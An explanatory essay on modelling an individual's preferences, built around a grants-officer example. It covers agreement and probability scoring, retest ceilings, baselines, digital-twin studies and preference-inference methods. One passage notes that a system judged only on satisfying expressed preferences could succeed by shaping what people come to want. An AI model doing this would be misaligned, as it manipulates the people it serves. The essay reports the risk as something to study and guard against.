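If people construct preferences as they answer, a system should help them do so well and treat the result as provisional. Keswani and colleagues suggest telling people when they have given conflicting answers to the same case. The foundation could show the officer two similar applications that she decided differently and ask whether she stands by both decisions. She might find a difference that the model doesn't account for, or change one of her decisions.

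Another approach is to ask people about goals instead of single decisions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proposes asking people what an organ allocation system should achieve in the long run, then having a computer find the policy that best achieves it. This way, people don't have to judge methods, which they are often badly placed to do. But they may construct their answers about long-run goals too, so revision is still needed.

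Questioning people this way takes much more of their time than reading their files does. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger kidney study, only 132 completed all five sessions. Interview participants each received at least $20, and more if the interview ran over 45 minutes, and each interview covered only three cases. An assistant that questioned its user this closely about every errand would defeat the purpose of having one. People's choices are least stable in close decisions, so it makes sense to save the questions for those, though the answers will also be least reliable there.

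Asking can also change the preference. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a system judged only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences could succeed by shaping what they come to want. Choice blindness makes this a practical concern. If the officer reads a model's claim that she prefers established charities, she may accept it and supply reasons for it, even if it is wrong. It would be safer to have her decide again from the original applications before telling her what the model inferred.

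## How to score predictions of a person's decisions

A foundation that builds a model of its grants officer will want to know how often the model correctly predicts her decisions. But the same predictions can look nearly perfect under one scoring method and mediocre under another, and a model with no information about her can do well under several.

Suppose the foundation tests the model on 40 held-out applications. She funded 12 of them (30%). The model would also fund 12, including eight that she funded. They both reject the same 24, so they agree on 32 of the 40 applications.

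### Agreement and chance

The simplest score is raw accuracy:

accuracy = matching decisions / all decisions

Raw accuracy here is 32/40, or 80%. It counts every match equally, so it depends mostly on getting the common decision right. A program that rejects every application would score 70%. The 80% figure also doesn't show that the model would turn down four of the 12 applications she funded.

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

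κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two judges would reach if each funded applications at random at their own rate. If the officer and the model each funded 30% at random, they would both fund 9% of applications and both reject 49%, so p_e is 58%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. The program that rejects everything scores zero, because its observed agreement and its chance agreement are both 70%.

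Kappa depends on how often people say yes. If the officer and the model agree on 80% of applications, kappa is 0.60 when each funds half of them and slightly below zero when each funds a tenth. We therefore can't use it to compare models of two officers with very different funding rates. Ordinary kappa also counts small and large disagreements equally, which is a problem for ratings on a scale.

A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can give less weight to small disagreements and works with several judges and missing answers. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced each human annotator in a group in turn with a language model, and tested whether the group's alpha stayed about the same. It did for the MovieLens dataset but not for PolitiFact. This tests whether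 a model fits into a group, which it could do without resembling any particular member.

### One result, three descriptions

Now suppose the officer rereads the same 40 applications some weeks later, again funds 12, and makes the same decision on 34. Her retest ceiling is 85%, and her kappa with herself is 0.64. The foundation could truthfully report that the model reaches 94%, 81% or 67% of her own consistency. All three figures come from one formula:

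share of ceiling = (model's agreement − zero point) / (her agreement with herself − zero point)

| Description | Zero point | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0% | 80 / 85 | 94% |
| Kappa | 58%, the chance agreement | 22 / 27 | 81% |
| Distance from always rejecting | 70% | 10 / 15 | 67% |

The 94% is the least informative because a model would score zero only if it disagreed with her about every application, which is much worse than guessing. The 67% is the most useful to the foundation because the foundation could reach 70% agreement without building a model.

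Accuracy in published results can also be measured from either zero or chance. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that digital twins were 71.72% accurate, about 88% of the 81.72% accuracy of people retaking the same tasks. Random guessing was 59.17% accurate, so the twins achieved 56% of the possible improvement from chance to retest accuracy.

### Scores for ratings

When the officer gives each application a score out of 100, exact matches are too much to expect. Many studies use this instead:

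accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer) / (range of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This measure rewards close predictions, but most guesses are fairly close. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that random answers scored 0.629 across its studies. Always predicting a person's average scores even higher. If the officer's scores average 60 and are typically 12 points away from that average, a program that predicts 60 for every application scores 0.88.

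Another common score is the correlation between predictions and answers:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a prediction, y is the matching answer, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A program that always predicts 60 gets no credit, but a model whose predictions were always 20 points too low would have a perfect correlation (r = 1). Since she funds anything that gets 70 or more, that model would fund only the applications she scored at 90 or above.

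Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A model given their full records predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the model with the records correctly predicts which person feels less in control.

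Neither score directly measures whether predictions vary as much as people's answers do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) therefore reports both scores along with the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the human answers. A ratio well below 1 means the model makes people look more alike than they are.

### Scores for stated probabilities

For a borderline application that the officer would fund on 60% of days, the best forecast is 60%. Raw accuracy has no way to reward that forecast, but the Brier score does:

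Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability that she will fund the application, and y is 1 if she funds it and 0 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

If the model in the example is certain of every decision, its eight mistakes out of 40 give it a Brier score of 0.20. That is barely better than giving every application a 30% chance, which scores 0.21. If it instead gives a 67% chance to the 12 applications it would fund and a 14% chance to the other 28, which is how often she funded each group, its score improves to 0.15, although its decisions and raw accuracy haven't changed.

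A low Brier score can also just mean that the outcome is rare. If she funded only 2% of applications, forecasting 2% every time would score about 0.02. The Brier skill score corrects for this by dividing the model's score by the score from always forecasting the overall rate, then subtracting the result from 1. The certain model has a skill of 0.05 and the better calibrated one 0.27. Papers also use different versions of the Brier score, so it helps to check which one. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) adds up the squared errors over every possible answer, which doubles the score when there are only two.

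### Correlation within a person and across people

Researchers compute correlations in two ways. Suppose the officer and two colleagues score the same three applications, and a model predicts that each of them will give an application its average score.

| | Hospice | School | Orchestra | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants officer | 90 | 60 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Colleague A | 80 | 70 | 30 | 0.94 |
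| Colleague B | 70 | 50 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Model's prediction for everyone | 80 | 60 | 40 | |

The right-hand column gives the correlation across questions within one person. It averages 0.81, even though the model can't distinguish between the three people. The correlation across people within one question instead compares the numbers in a single column. For the hospice, it measures how well the model predicts who likes it more. The model predicts 80 for everyone, so this correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

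The difference can be very large. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated people's choices in five economic games, such as how much money to give to a stranger. When the simulations were given only a person's demographics, the average correlation between simulated and actual choices was 0.56 across the games within a person, but 0.04 across people within a game. These simulations mostly reproduced differences between games in how much money people part with. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern in digital twins given much richer records.

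If the foundation only wants a first reader that ranks applications as the officer would, the correlation within her own scores is a reasonable measure, even if the model might predict her colleagues' scores equally well. But to claim that the model has learned her preferences in particular, the foundation needs her colleagues to score the same applications.

### Measuring the retest ceiling

Park and colleagues measured the retest ceiling by repeating their questions after two weeks. People gave the same answer to 79.5% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

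The length of the interval affects the ceiling. If the officer reread her applications after two days, she would remember many of her decisions and repeat them, so the ceiling would be too high and the model would look worse than it is. After two years, her views might have changed, and the lower ceiling would make the model look better than it is. Park and colleagues compared their two-week results with an earlier study that surveyed people two years apart. People were more consistent over two weeks on 108 of the 131 questions the studies shared. A sensible interval is about as long as the gap between the record and the decisions the model has to predict.

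A small retest also gives an imprecise estimate of the officer's consistency. With 34 matches out of 40, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%. The model has covered only 43% of the distance from the accuracy of always rejecting to the ceiling if the true figure is 93%, but has already passed the ceiling if it is 71%.

A model can agree with her more often than she agrees with herself because, as in the kidney studies, people give their usual answer more often than they give the same answer twice. Suppose she makes the same decision 85% of the time when she sees an application again. If she is equally likely to slip on every application, a model that always gave her usual decision would agree with her 92% of the time. If all her inconsistency comes from applications on which she is equally likely to decide either way, the model would agree with her 85% of the time.

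Inconsistent answers also lower a correlation. Charles Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without this noise:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the predictions)

Reliability is the correlation between two sets of answers from the same source. Suppose the model's predictions correlate 0.60 with the officer's scores, her scores correlate 0.81 with a second set she gave, and the model gives identical predictions every time. The corrected correlation is 0.60 / √0.81, or 0.67. If a small retest had by chance put her reliability at 0.49, the same formula would give 0.86.

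A corrected correlation measures how well the model tracks her stable opinion, not how well it will predict her next score. It should be compared with 1, because the correction already allows for her inconsistency. In Park and colleagues' study, the best-informed simulations that had not been trained on the survey correlated 0.64 with people's answers on questions with ordered options, or 0.74 after correction. People's retest correlation was 0.76. Comparing 0.74 with 0.76 would allow for the same noise twice and make the simulations look almost as good as the people themselves.

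### Baselines and controls

A score means little until we know what a model could score without the person's record. The least demanding baseline uses no information about the person. It might guess at random, always give the most common answer, or be the same language model with an empty profile. The choice matters, since Park and colleagues report 35% for random guessing and 59.3% for the most common answer on the General Social Survey questions.

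A demographic baseline gives the model only facts such as age, sex and income. For the grants officer, it would be useful to add a job description. If the model predicts her decisions as well when given only the fact that she is an experienced officer at this type of foundation as it does when given her files, the foundation didn't need the files.

A pooled model is often harder to beat, since it learns from other people's answers to the same questions. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used a very simple one, which predicts that each person will give the average of everyone else's answers. It was more accurate than the language model in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model, which had usually not seen other people's answers to those questions. The simple model also can't make predictions for a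 question that no one has answered yet. But the result shows that a high accuracy score is no evidence that a model has learned about individuals.

Swapping people's records is a more direct test. If the model predicts the officer's decisions equally well from a colleague's files, it isn't using anything specific to her. Ahn and colleagues ran a similar test, but swapped the predictions instead of the records. They first subtracted the average answer to each question from both the predictions and the real answers, so that only differences between people remained. In one dataset, the predictions then explained 4.44% of the remaining variation in the answers. When they reassigned each person's predictions to someone else, the figure never rose above 0.036% in 10,000 reassignments. The model had therefore learned a little about how individuals differ.

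Wang, Shan and Ku gave language models eight of a person's survey answers, along with that person's demographic profile, a random person's profile or no profile. A random profile helped about as much as the right one in estimating overall opinion, but only the right one improved predictions of individual answers.

The swap also showed that the typical model's differences between income groups came almost entirely from the income labels. In the real survey, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold investments such as stocks outside a retirement account. After the swap, the typical model's answers differed by 51 points between people labelled with those incomes, but by only 2 points between people who actually had them. A test that checked only whether the model reproduced the known income gap would have missed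 this.

The record must not contain the answers either. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question, a total of 54,694 pairs, and removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview. One was whether the person's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the person was growing up. For the officer, the foundation should remove any notes she wrote after making a decision and check for charities that submitted almost the same application twice.

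Finally, the test needs cases that are in neither the record nor the language model's training data. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins, like people, tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known published experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the published results were in the model's training data. The officer's private decisions are unlikely to be in that data, but her foundation's published list of grants might be.

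### Whether predictions can replace human answers

A researcher may care more about an average than about any one person, and hope to ask fewer people by using predictions for the rest. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard for this use statistical substitutability. Predictions meet it if an analysis that combines them with fewer human answers is still valid and at least as precise as one with the full number of human answers.

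Suppose the foundation wants to know what share of 1,000 applications the officer would fund, but she has time to read only 100. It can combine her decisions with the model's:

estimate = her rate on the 100 + λ × (model's rate on the other 900 − model's rate on the 100)

If she and the model each fund 30% of the 100 applications she read, and the model would fund 36% of the rest, the unread applications are probably a little better. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that 6-point difference to add to her 30%. With λ at 0.47, the estimate is about 33%. If the model's funding rate is too high by the same amount in both groups, the error cancels out in the subtraction.

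The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the model's predictions and the human answers:

largest possible reduction in variance = ρ² / (1 + n/N)

Here n is the number of cases with human answers and N is the number with predictions only. The model in the running example has a correlation of 0.52 with the officer (the same as its kappa, since both fund 30%), so its predictions can reduce the variance by about a quarter. Having her read about a third more applications would have the same effect. Because the correlation is squared, weak predictions barely help. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance by at most 4%, however many predictions the researcher adds.

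For an experiment that compares two groups, the relevant correlation is the one within each group. Wang, Hunt and colleagues examined 12 such experiments using digital twins. In one, people made different choices when the same outcomes were framed differently. The average effect was similar for people (0.76 standard deviations) and their twins (0.94), but the correlation within groups was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who would answer above or below their group's average. In another experiment, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction, but the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the 12.

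The researchers then simulated studies that had collected only 90% of the planned human answers, and tested whether the twins could make up for the missing 10%. This requires a correlation of about 0.32, and even the best of the 12 experiments fell short. The twins failed in all 500 attempts at each experiment. When the researchers assumed a much smaller planned study of 128 people, the twins succeeded in 18% of attempts at the best experiment, because chance variation sometimes pushed the estimated correlation over the threshold.

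## Whether a personal record adds anything to demographics

The two largest tests of digital twins seem to disagree. Peng and colleagues gave a language model 500 of each person's answers, and it predicted their new answers almost no better than from demographics alone. Park and colleagues gave a model a two-hour interview and a set of survey answers, and its accuracy rose by twelve percentage points. The grants officer's foundation wants to know which result applies to her, because collecting her files is worthwhile only if a job description would do much worse.

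### Five hundred answers and almost no gain

Peng and colleagues worked with the panel from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, about 2,000 Americans who had each spent around two and a half hours answering 500 questions. Only 14 questions were about demographics. The rest included 279 from personality tests, 85 on cognitive abilities, 34 on economic preferences, 48 from experiments on biases in judgment, and 40 from a pricing study.

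The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes. They asked people, for example, how willing they were to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job. 1,784 panel members took part, and their twins answered the same questions.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
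| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With partial credit for near misses, the model scored 0.105 higher than random answers without knowing anything about the person. Demographics added 0.012, and the other 486 answers added 0.002, which is not statistically significant.

The full record helped the twins predict which people would give higher answers than others. The correlation isn't zero without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

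These results came from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models and a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained further on the panel's data. The highest correlation was 0.232, from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a separate analysis of Twin-2K-500 twins in which the full record did not help either. Accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers.

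### Five ways the twins went wrong

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the twins' errors and named five distortions.

They call one of them insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too much alike. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no personal information, but 0.252 away from the real person's answer. Some of this is what a good predictor should do, because if a model can't tell whether someone will answer 2 or 6, 4 is the safest guess. But a researcher who treats such guesses as a sample of the public will underestimate how much people differ.

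Stereotyping means relying too heavily on demographics. Predictions from twins with full records differed by 0.132 from those of twins with demographics alone, so the other 486 answers changed the predictions fairly little.

The twins showed representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views and religious attendance. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar problem in Pew Research Center surveys of digital twins, which estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

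The twins' answers also had ideological biases. Compared with answers from the people the twins represented, they showed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare, a more favorable view of technology, and more acceptance of employers using algorithms in hiring.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning that the twins' answers drew on facts people didn't know and avoided mistakes people made. Zhang and Ma found the same thing when they built twins of the Twin-2K-500 panel with six other models and repeated 16 experiments on biases in judgment. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced 5 to 11 of the effects seen in people. In one experiment, people's estimates of the number of African countries normally shift towards an arbitrary number they are shown, but twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases.

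The grants officer's twin might be too rational in the same way. If she marks an application down because the one before it was excellent, her twin may not do the same. The foundation would count that as an error if it wanted to predict her decision, but perhaps as an improvement if it wanted the decision she would endorse on reflection.

### A gain of twelve points from interviews and surveys

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans. An AI system interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours, using other researchers' script, which covered life stories, work, health, money and politics. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

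The 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers gave it different parts of each person's record and had it answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as that person, always withholding the answer it was predicting. The last column of the table below shows each score relative to the score from giving everyone the most common answer to each question.

| Information used | Accuracy | Distance covered from the most common answer to the retest ceiling |
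|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and surveys, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

For the fine-tuned result, the researchers trained a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they trained it with demographics instead of interviews and surveys, it reached only 62.2%. Training on other people's answers therefore worked better when the model also had a rich record of the person it was predicting.

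Records also improved predictions of personality. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average error fell from 0.65 with demographics to 0.47 with interviews and surveys. People retaking the questionnaire differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30.

In the economic games, however, interviews and surveys did not predict people's choices better than demographics did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's choices were not very stable, but the error between their first and second attempts was only 0.21, so a better model could have improved on all of these predictions.

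### What became of the 85% figure

The 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study is widely quoted as finding that twins built from interviews were 85% accurate. That figure is the share of answers the twins got right divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, so the twins got fewer than 85% of answers right. It also came from an older model, GPT-4o.

On the revised set of questions, GPT-4o with an interview gets 65.6% of answers right, which is 83% of the participants' own consistency. But giving everyone the most common answer already reaches about 75% of that consistency. Measured as in the table, GPT-4o with an interview closes only 31% of the gap between the most common answer and the participants' own consistency. The revised study therefore makes the 2024 result look less impressive, but it also reports a much better result from a newer model with a fuller record.

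Peng and colleagues objected that people outside the project couldn't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues have since dropped the near-duplicate questions, which lowers the accuracy of the interview-based predictions by about three points. This answers much of the objection, but the interviews are still private, so outsiders can't check for any remaining overlap. Three of Park's group have also co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

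### The five distortions in the second study

Park and colleagues tested their own simulations for the distortions Peng and colleagues found. The table gives the results that directly compare demographics with the richer record.

| Test | Demographics only | Interview and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's answers when it has no personal information | 75% | 64% |
| Agreement with the person | 61% | 73% |
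| Gap in accuracy between education groups | 6.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Gap in accuracy between income groups | 3.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Political lean, in standard deviations | 0.03 liberal | 0.01 conservative |

Simulations based on demographics alone had the individuation problem that Peng and colleagues describe, and agreed more with the generic model than with the person. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed more with the person. The richer record also reduced stereotyping. Simulations based on a short paragraph people wrote about themselves agreed with a demographic prediction 15.6 points more often than with the person, while those based on interviews and surveys agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic prediction.

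Most gaps between groups also narrowed, although the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The test for ideological bias was narrower than the original. It measured only liberal or conservative lean, and there was hardly any even with demographics alone. It did not measure whether the simulations were too trusting of people or technology, which is what Peng and colleagues had mainly found.

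In the economic games, simulations given interviews and surveys were about as hyper-rational (biased towards the choice that earns the most money) as simulations given only demographics.

### Why the results differ

The choice of language model explains little of the disagreement. In Park and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was 12.1 points more accurate when it had interviews and surveys instead of demographics, even though it is older than the GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues used. Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o with either kind of input, but its gain was almost the same, at 12.4 points.

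Scoring explains some of the difference between the two studies' results. Park and colleagues count a survey answer as right only if it matches exactly, while Peng and colleagues give partial credit for close answers. Partial credit makes improvements look smaller. In Park and colleagues' personality results, interviews and surveys closed about half of the gap in accuracy between predictions from demographics and people's own consistency, but on Peng and colleagues' scale that would be a rise from 0.84 to 0.88. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations in Peng and colleagues' study were also low.

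The demographic baselines differ too. Park and colleagues used age, gender, race, political ideology and party. Peng and colleagues used 14 facts, including education, income, religion, marital status and employment, so their baseline was harder to beat. Some of the twelve-point gain could come from interview answers that Peng and colleagues would have counted as demographics.

The record's format seems to matter little. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and survey answers worked equally well when used alone. Shortening the record also had little effect. Randomly deleting 80% of each interview in the same study lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%, and Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full record.

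The most important difference between the two studies is probably how closely the record is related to the questions. Both teams tested this without a language model, using boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method that learns from other people's answers to the same question. In Park and colleagues' data, the trees were 62.1% accurate with demographics and 72.6% accurate when they also had the person's other survey answers. In Peng and colleagues' data, the full record barely improved the trees' accuracy, and the correlation between their predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people. So answers to one part of a social survey help predict the rest of it much more than personality and ability tests help predict whether someone will share a particular article.

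This also suggests that the twins in Peng and colleagues' study used the record better than their scores indicate. They predicted differences between people as well as trees trained on about 180 people's answers to each new question, without being given any of those answers. They predicted exact answers only as well as trees trained on about 75 people's answers.

The economic games provide a useful check because they involved the same participants, records and model as the survey. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label what 200 of the interviews revealed. Participants had stated or implied their answers to 41% of the survey questions, but had given a basis for guessing how they would play a game in only 5.5% of cases. Simulations given interviews and surveys were no more accurate about the games than those given demographics, but the average correlation across people within a game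 rose from 0.04 to 0.11. Much as in Peng and colleagues' study, a rich record helped slightly in ranking people on an unfamiliar task but did not make the predictions more accurate.

Retrieving answers from the interview does not account for all of the gain on the survey. When an interview neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, simulations based on the interview were still about five points more accurate than those based on demographics. The model may have inferred something more general about the person, or the interviews may have contained clues that were not labeled.

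Zhang and Ma found more evidence that relevance matters by giving twins different information and having them complete personality questionnaires. Twins given answers related to the traits being measured did nearly as well as twins given the full record, and occasionally better, while twins given demographics did worse. But even the best twins did not reproduce the relationships among the questions. On one questionnaire, more than half of the questions differed significantly between twins and people in how strongly they were related to their trait. A twin and a person could therefore get the same score for openness from different patterns of answers.

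### Predicting people without knowing them

A twin also has to be compared with a model given no information about the person, which can be surprisingly good. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described people's work, families, friendships and deaths, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. GPT-5.4 chose a life from each of the same pairs.

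Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4's choice matched a given person's 66% of the time when it answered immediately (0.33) and 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their own choice only 74% of the time.

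The model could do this without understanding individuals. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people behaved as if they were answering at random 30% of the time, and that on average 80% of people really preferred the same life in each pair. Another person's answer is a poor guide because that person may be in the minority or may have answered at random. GPT-5.4 was more consistent than people, and picked the majority's favourite in an estimated 86 to 92% of pairs.

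We can use these estimates to work out how much personal information could help. Someone who always named the majority's favourite would agree with a person's choice about 71% of the time:

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71

The first term covers answers that follow the person's real preference, and the second covers random answers, half of which match by chance. For someone who knew each person's real preference, the 0.80 would become 1 and agreement would rise to 85%. A perfect record could therefore add about 14 percentage points.

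Abdel Haq and colleagues didn't find any of those 14 points. They told GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes to matters such as longevity, work and risk. Neither the demographics nor the answers made a meaningful difference. Eight answers contain far less information than a two-hour interview, but they were about the things that varied between the stories, so a record on the right topic doesn't always help.

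A company that sells personalised AI could truthfully advertise that its twin predicts customers' choices better than another person would, even if it gave every customer the same twin. To justify calling the twin personalised, the company would need to show that it beats the same model given no personal information, and also the same model given only a good set of demographics. Peng and colleagues' twins passed both tests on correlation, but on accuracy they passed the first by a small margin and failed the second.

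### Which questions benefit from a record

A personal record clearly helps to predict social attitudes, beliefs and facts about a person's life when it covers related topics. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and surveys together predicted answers better than demographics did in every section of the General Social Survey. Records may also help to predict responses to products. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that adding interview transcripts to demographics generally improved predictions of how consumers would respond to marketing, but that AI-moderated interviews were no more useful than interviews with a fixed set of questions.

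The evidence on politics is mixed. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) lists politics, religion and family among the more reliable topics, and questions that depend on lived experience or self-assessment among the less reliable. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others. The findings may differ because a general survey asks about long-held views, while many of Peng and colleagues' studies asked for reactions to something new. The twins also did worse where people might want to give a socially acceptable answer, so any question that people find embarrassing calls for caution.

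Better predictions of individuals don't make simulations a reliable substitute for people in experiments. Park and colleagues ran five experiments on both their participants and simulations of them. The median simulated effect was 8.2 times as large as the real one when the simulations were built from demographics, and 4.9 times as large when they were built from interviews and surveys. A researcher who used the simulated effects to plan a study would recruit far too few people.

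Past choices might improve predictions of what people do when money is at stake, which interviews and surveys have not been shown to do. Earlier choices did so in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, where the model had to predict more choices of the same kind. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour to what people say about themselves.

The officer's 200 past decisions are a record of this kind, so they are more promising than a personality test or a long interview about her life. They would probably be most useful for predicting her decisions on similar applications. If the foundation started offering loans, she would have to consider things that her grant decisions never involved, such as whether a charity could repay the money. Her past decisions might then add little to what the foundation could guess about any experienced officer.

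## Whether language models find unstated preferences and apply them rightly

A digital twin of the grants officer only has to answer as she would. A language model that writes letters or runs errands for her also has to work out what she likes and apply those preferences only where she would want them applied. For example, she may enjoy jokes in messages from colleagues but not want one in a rejection letter to a hospice.

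### From a record to a list of preferences

In *PREDICT* (2024), Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues describe a method for turning examples of what someone does into written preferences. Suppose the foundation uses it to learn how the officer writes rejection letters:

1. The model drafts a letter using the preferences it has inferred so far, which at first means none.
2. It compares the draft with the letter she actually wrote. If the two differ, it proposes preferences that would explain the difference, such as "keep it short and invite the applicant to try again". It then writes another draft with these preferences and compares again, up to three times per letter.
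3. It splits the proposal into parts, here "keep it short" and "invite the applicant to try again".
4. It checks each part against several of her letters. A letter scores +2 if it strongly confirms the preference, −2 if it strongly contradicts it, and something in between otherwise. The system drops any part that averages below 0.25 over two or more letters.

Suppose three letters score +2, +1 and +2 for brevity, and −1, −1 and +2 for inviting the applicant to try again. The averages are 1.67 and 0, so the system keeps the preference for brevity and drops the other. If the two preferences had not been split, the system would have had to keep or drop both. Before writing a new letter, the system finds up to five similar examples and merges their preferences into one list.

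Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PREDICT, their method for inferring preferences, on simulated users, with GPT-4o making the inferences. In one task, an agent collected objects on a small grid for users who liked some shapes and colours and disliked others. In two more, it wrote summaries and emails for users played by GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 is the agent's score when given no preferences and 100 is its score when given the true ones, PREDICT reached about 69 for the grid, 72 for the summaries and 75 for the emails, using five examples from each user.

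*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, CIPHER, which learns from edits. A model drafts a text, a user corrects it, and the model infers a preference that would explain the correction. GPT-4 played the user in a test environment called PRELUDE. On PREDICT's two writing tasks, CIPHER scored about 32 on average, 41 points below PREDICT. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also tested a stripped-down PREDICT that was essentially CIPHER with different prompts. It scored about 63, so the prompts account for about three-quarters of the difference. Repeated drafting, splitting and checking added only about ten points and made the model process about six times as much text.

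PRELUDE scored an assistant by how much the user had to edit its drafts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that this score correlated only weakly with how accurately the assistant had inferred the user's preferences, partly because two drafts can follow the same preferences in very different words. A passable draft that the user accepts also counts as a complete success, and the draft influences the user's edits. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues instead had the simulated user write each text from scratch. The foundation would probably also learn more about the officer's style from letters she wrote herself than from drafts she corrected.

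Showing the model her old letters might work just as well as listing her preferences. In the writing tasks, a model given earlier examples but no written preferences scored about 78, and one given both scored about 91. Examples worked best for formats, such as a screenplay, and written preferences worked best for tone, such as being sharply critical. This fits the evidence that written criteria leave something out, though the officer can read and correct a list.

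Some systems collect a much wider range of evidence. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system that feeds a model screenshots of a person's computer. The model writes statements about the person, assigns each a confidence level, and revises them as new screenshots arrive. While one of the researchers was writing the paper, it correctly identified the section they were working on. On the officer's computer, such a system might find that she opens every applicant's budget first, which her files wouldn't show. The confidence levels are useful because a screenshot, like a message, often reflects only the circumstances of the moment.

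### Asking a few questions first

CLIPR, the method in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), starts by asking the user questions. A model receives sample requests with several possible actions for each, but not the user's choices. It looks for features on which the actions differ, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks about any that the conversation hasn't settled. It then writes a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold".

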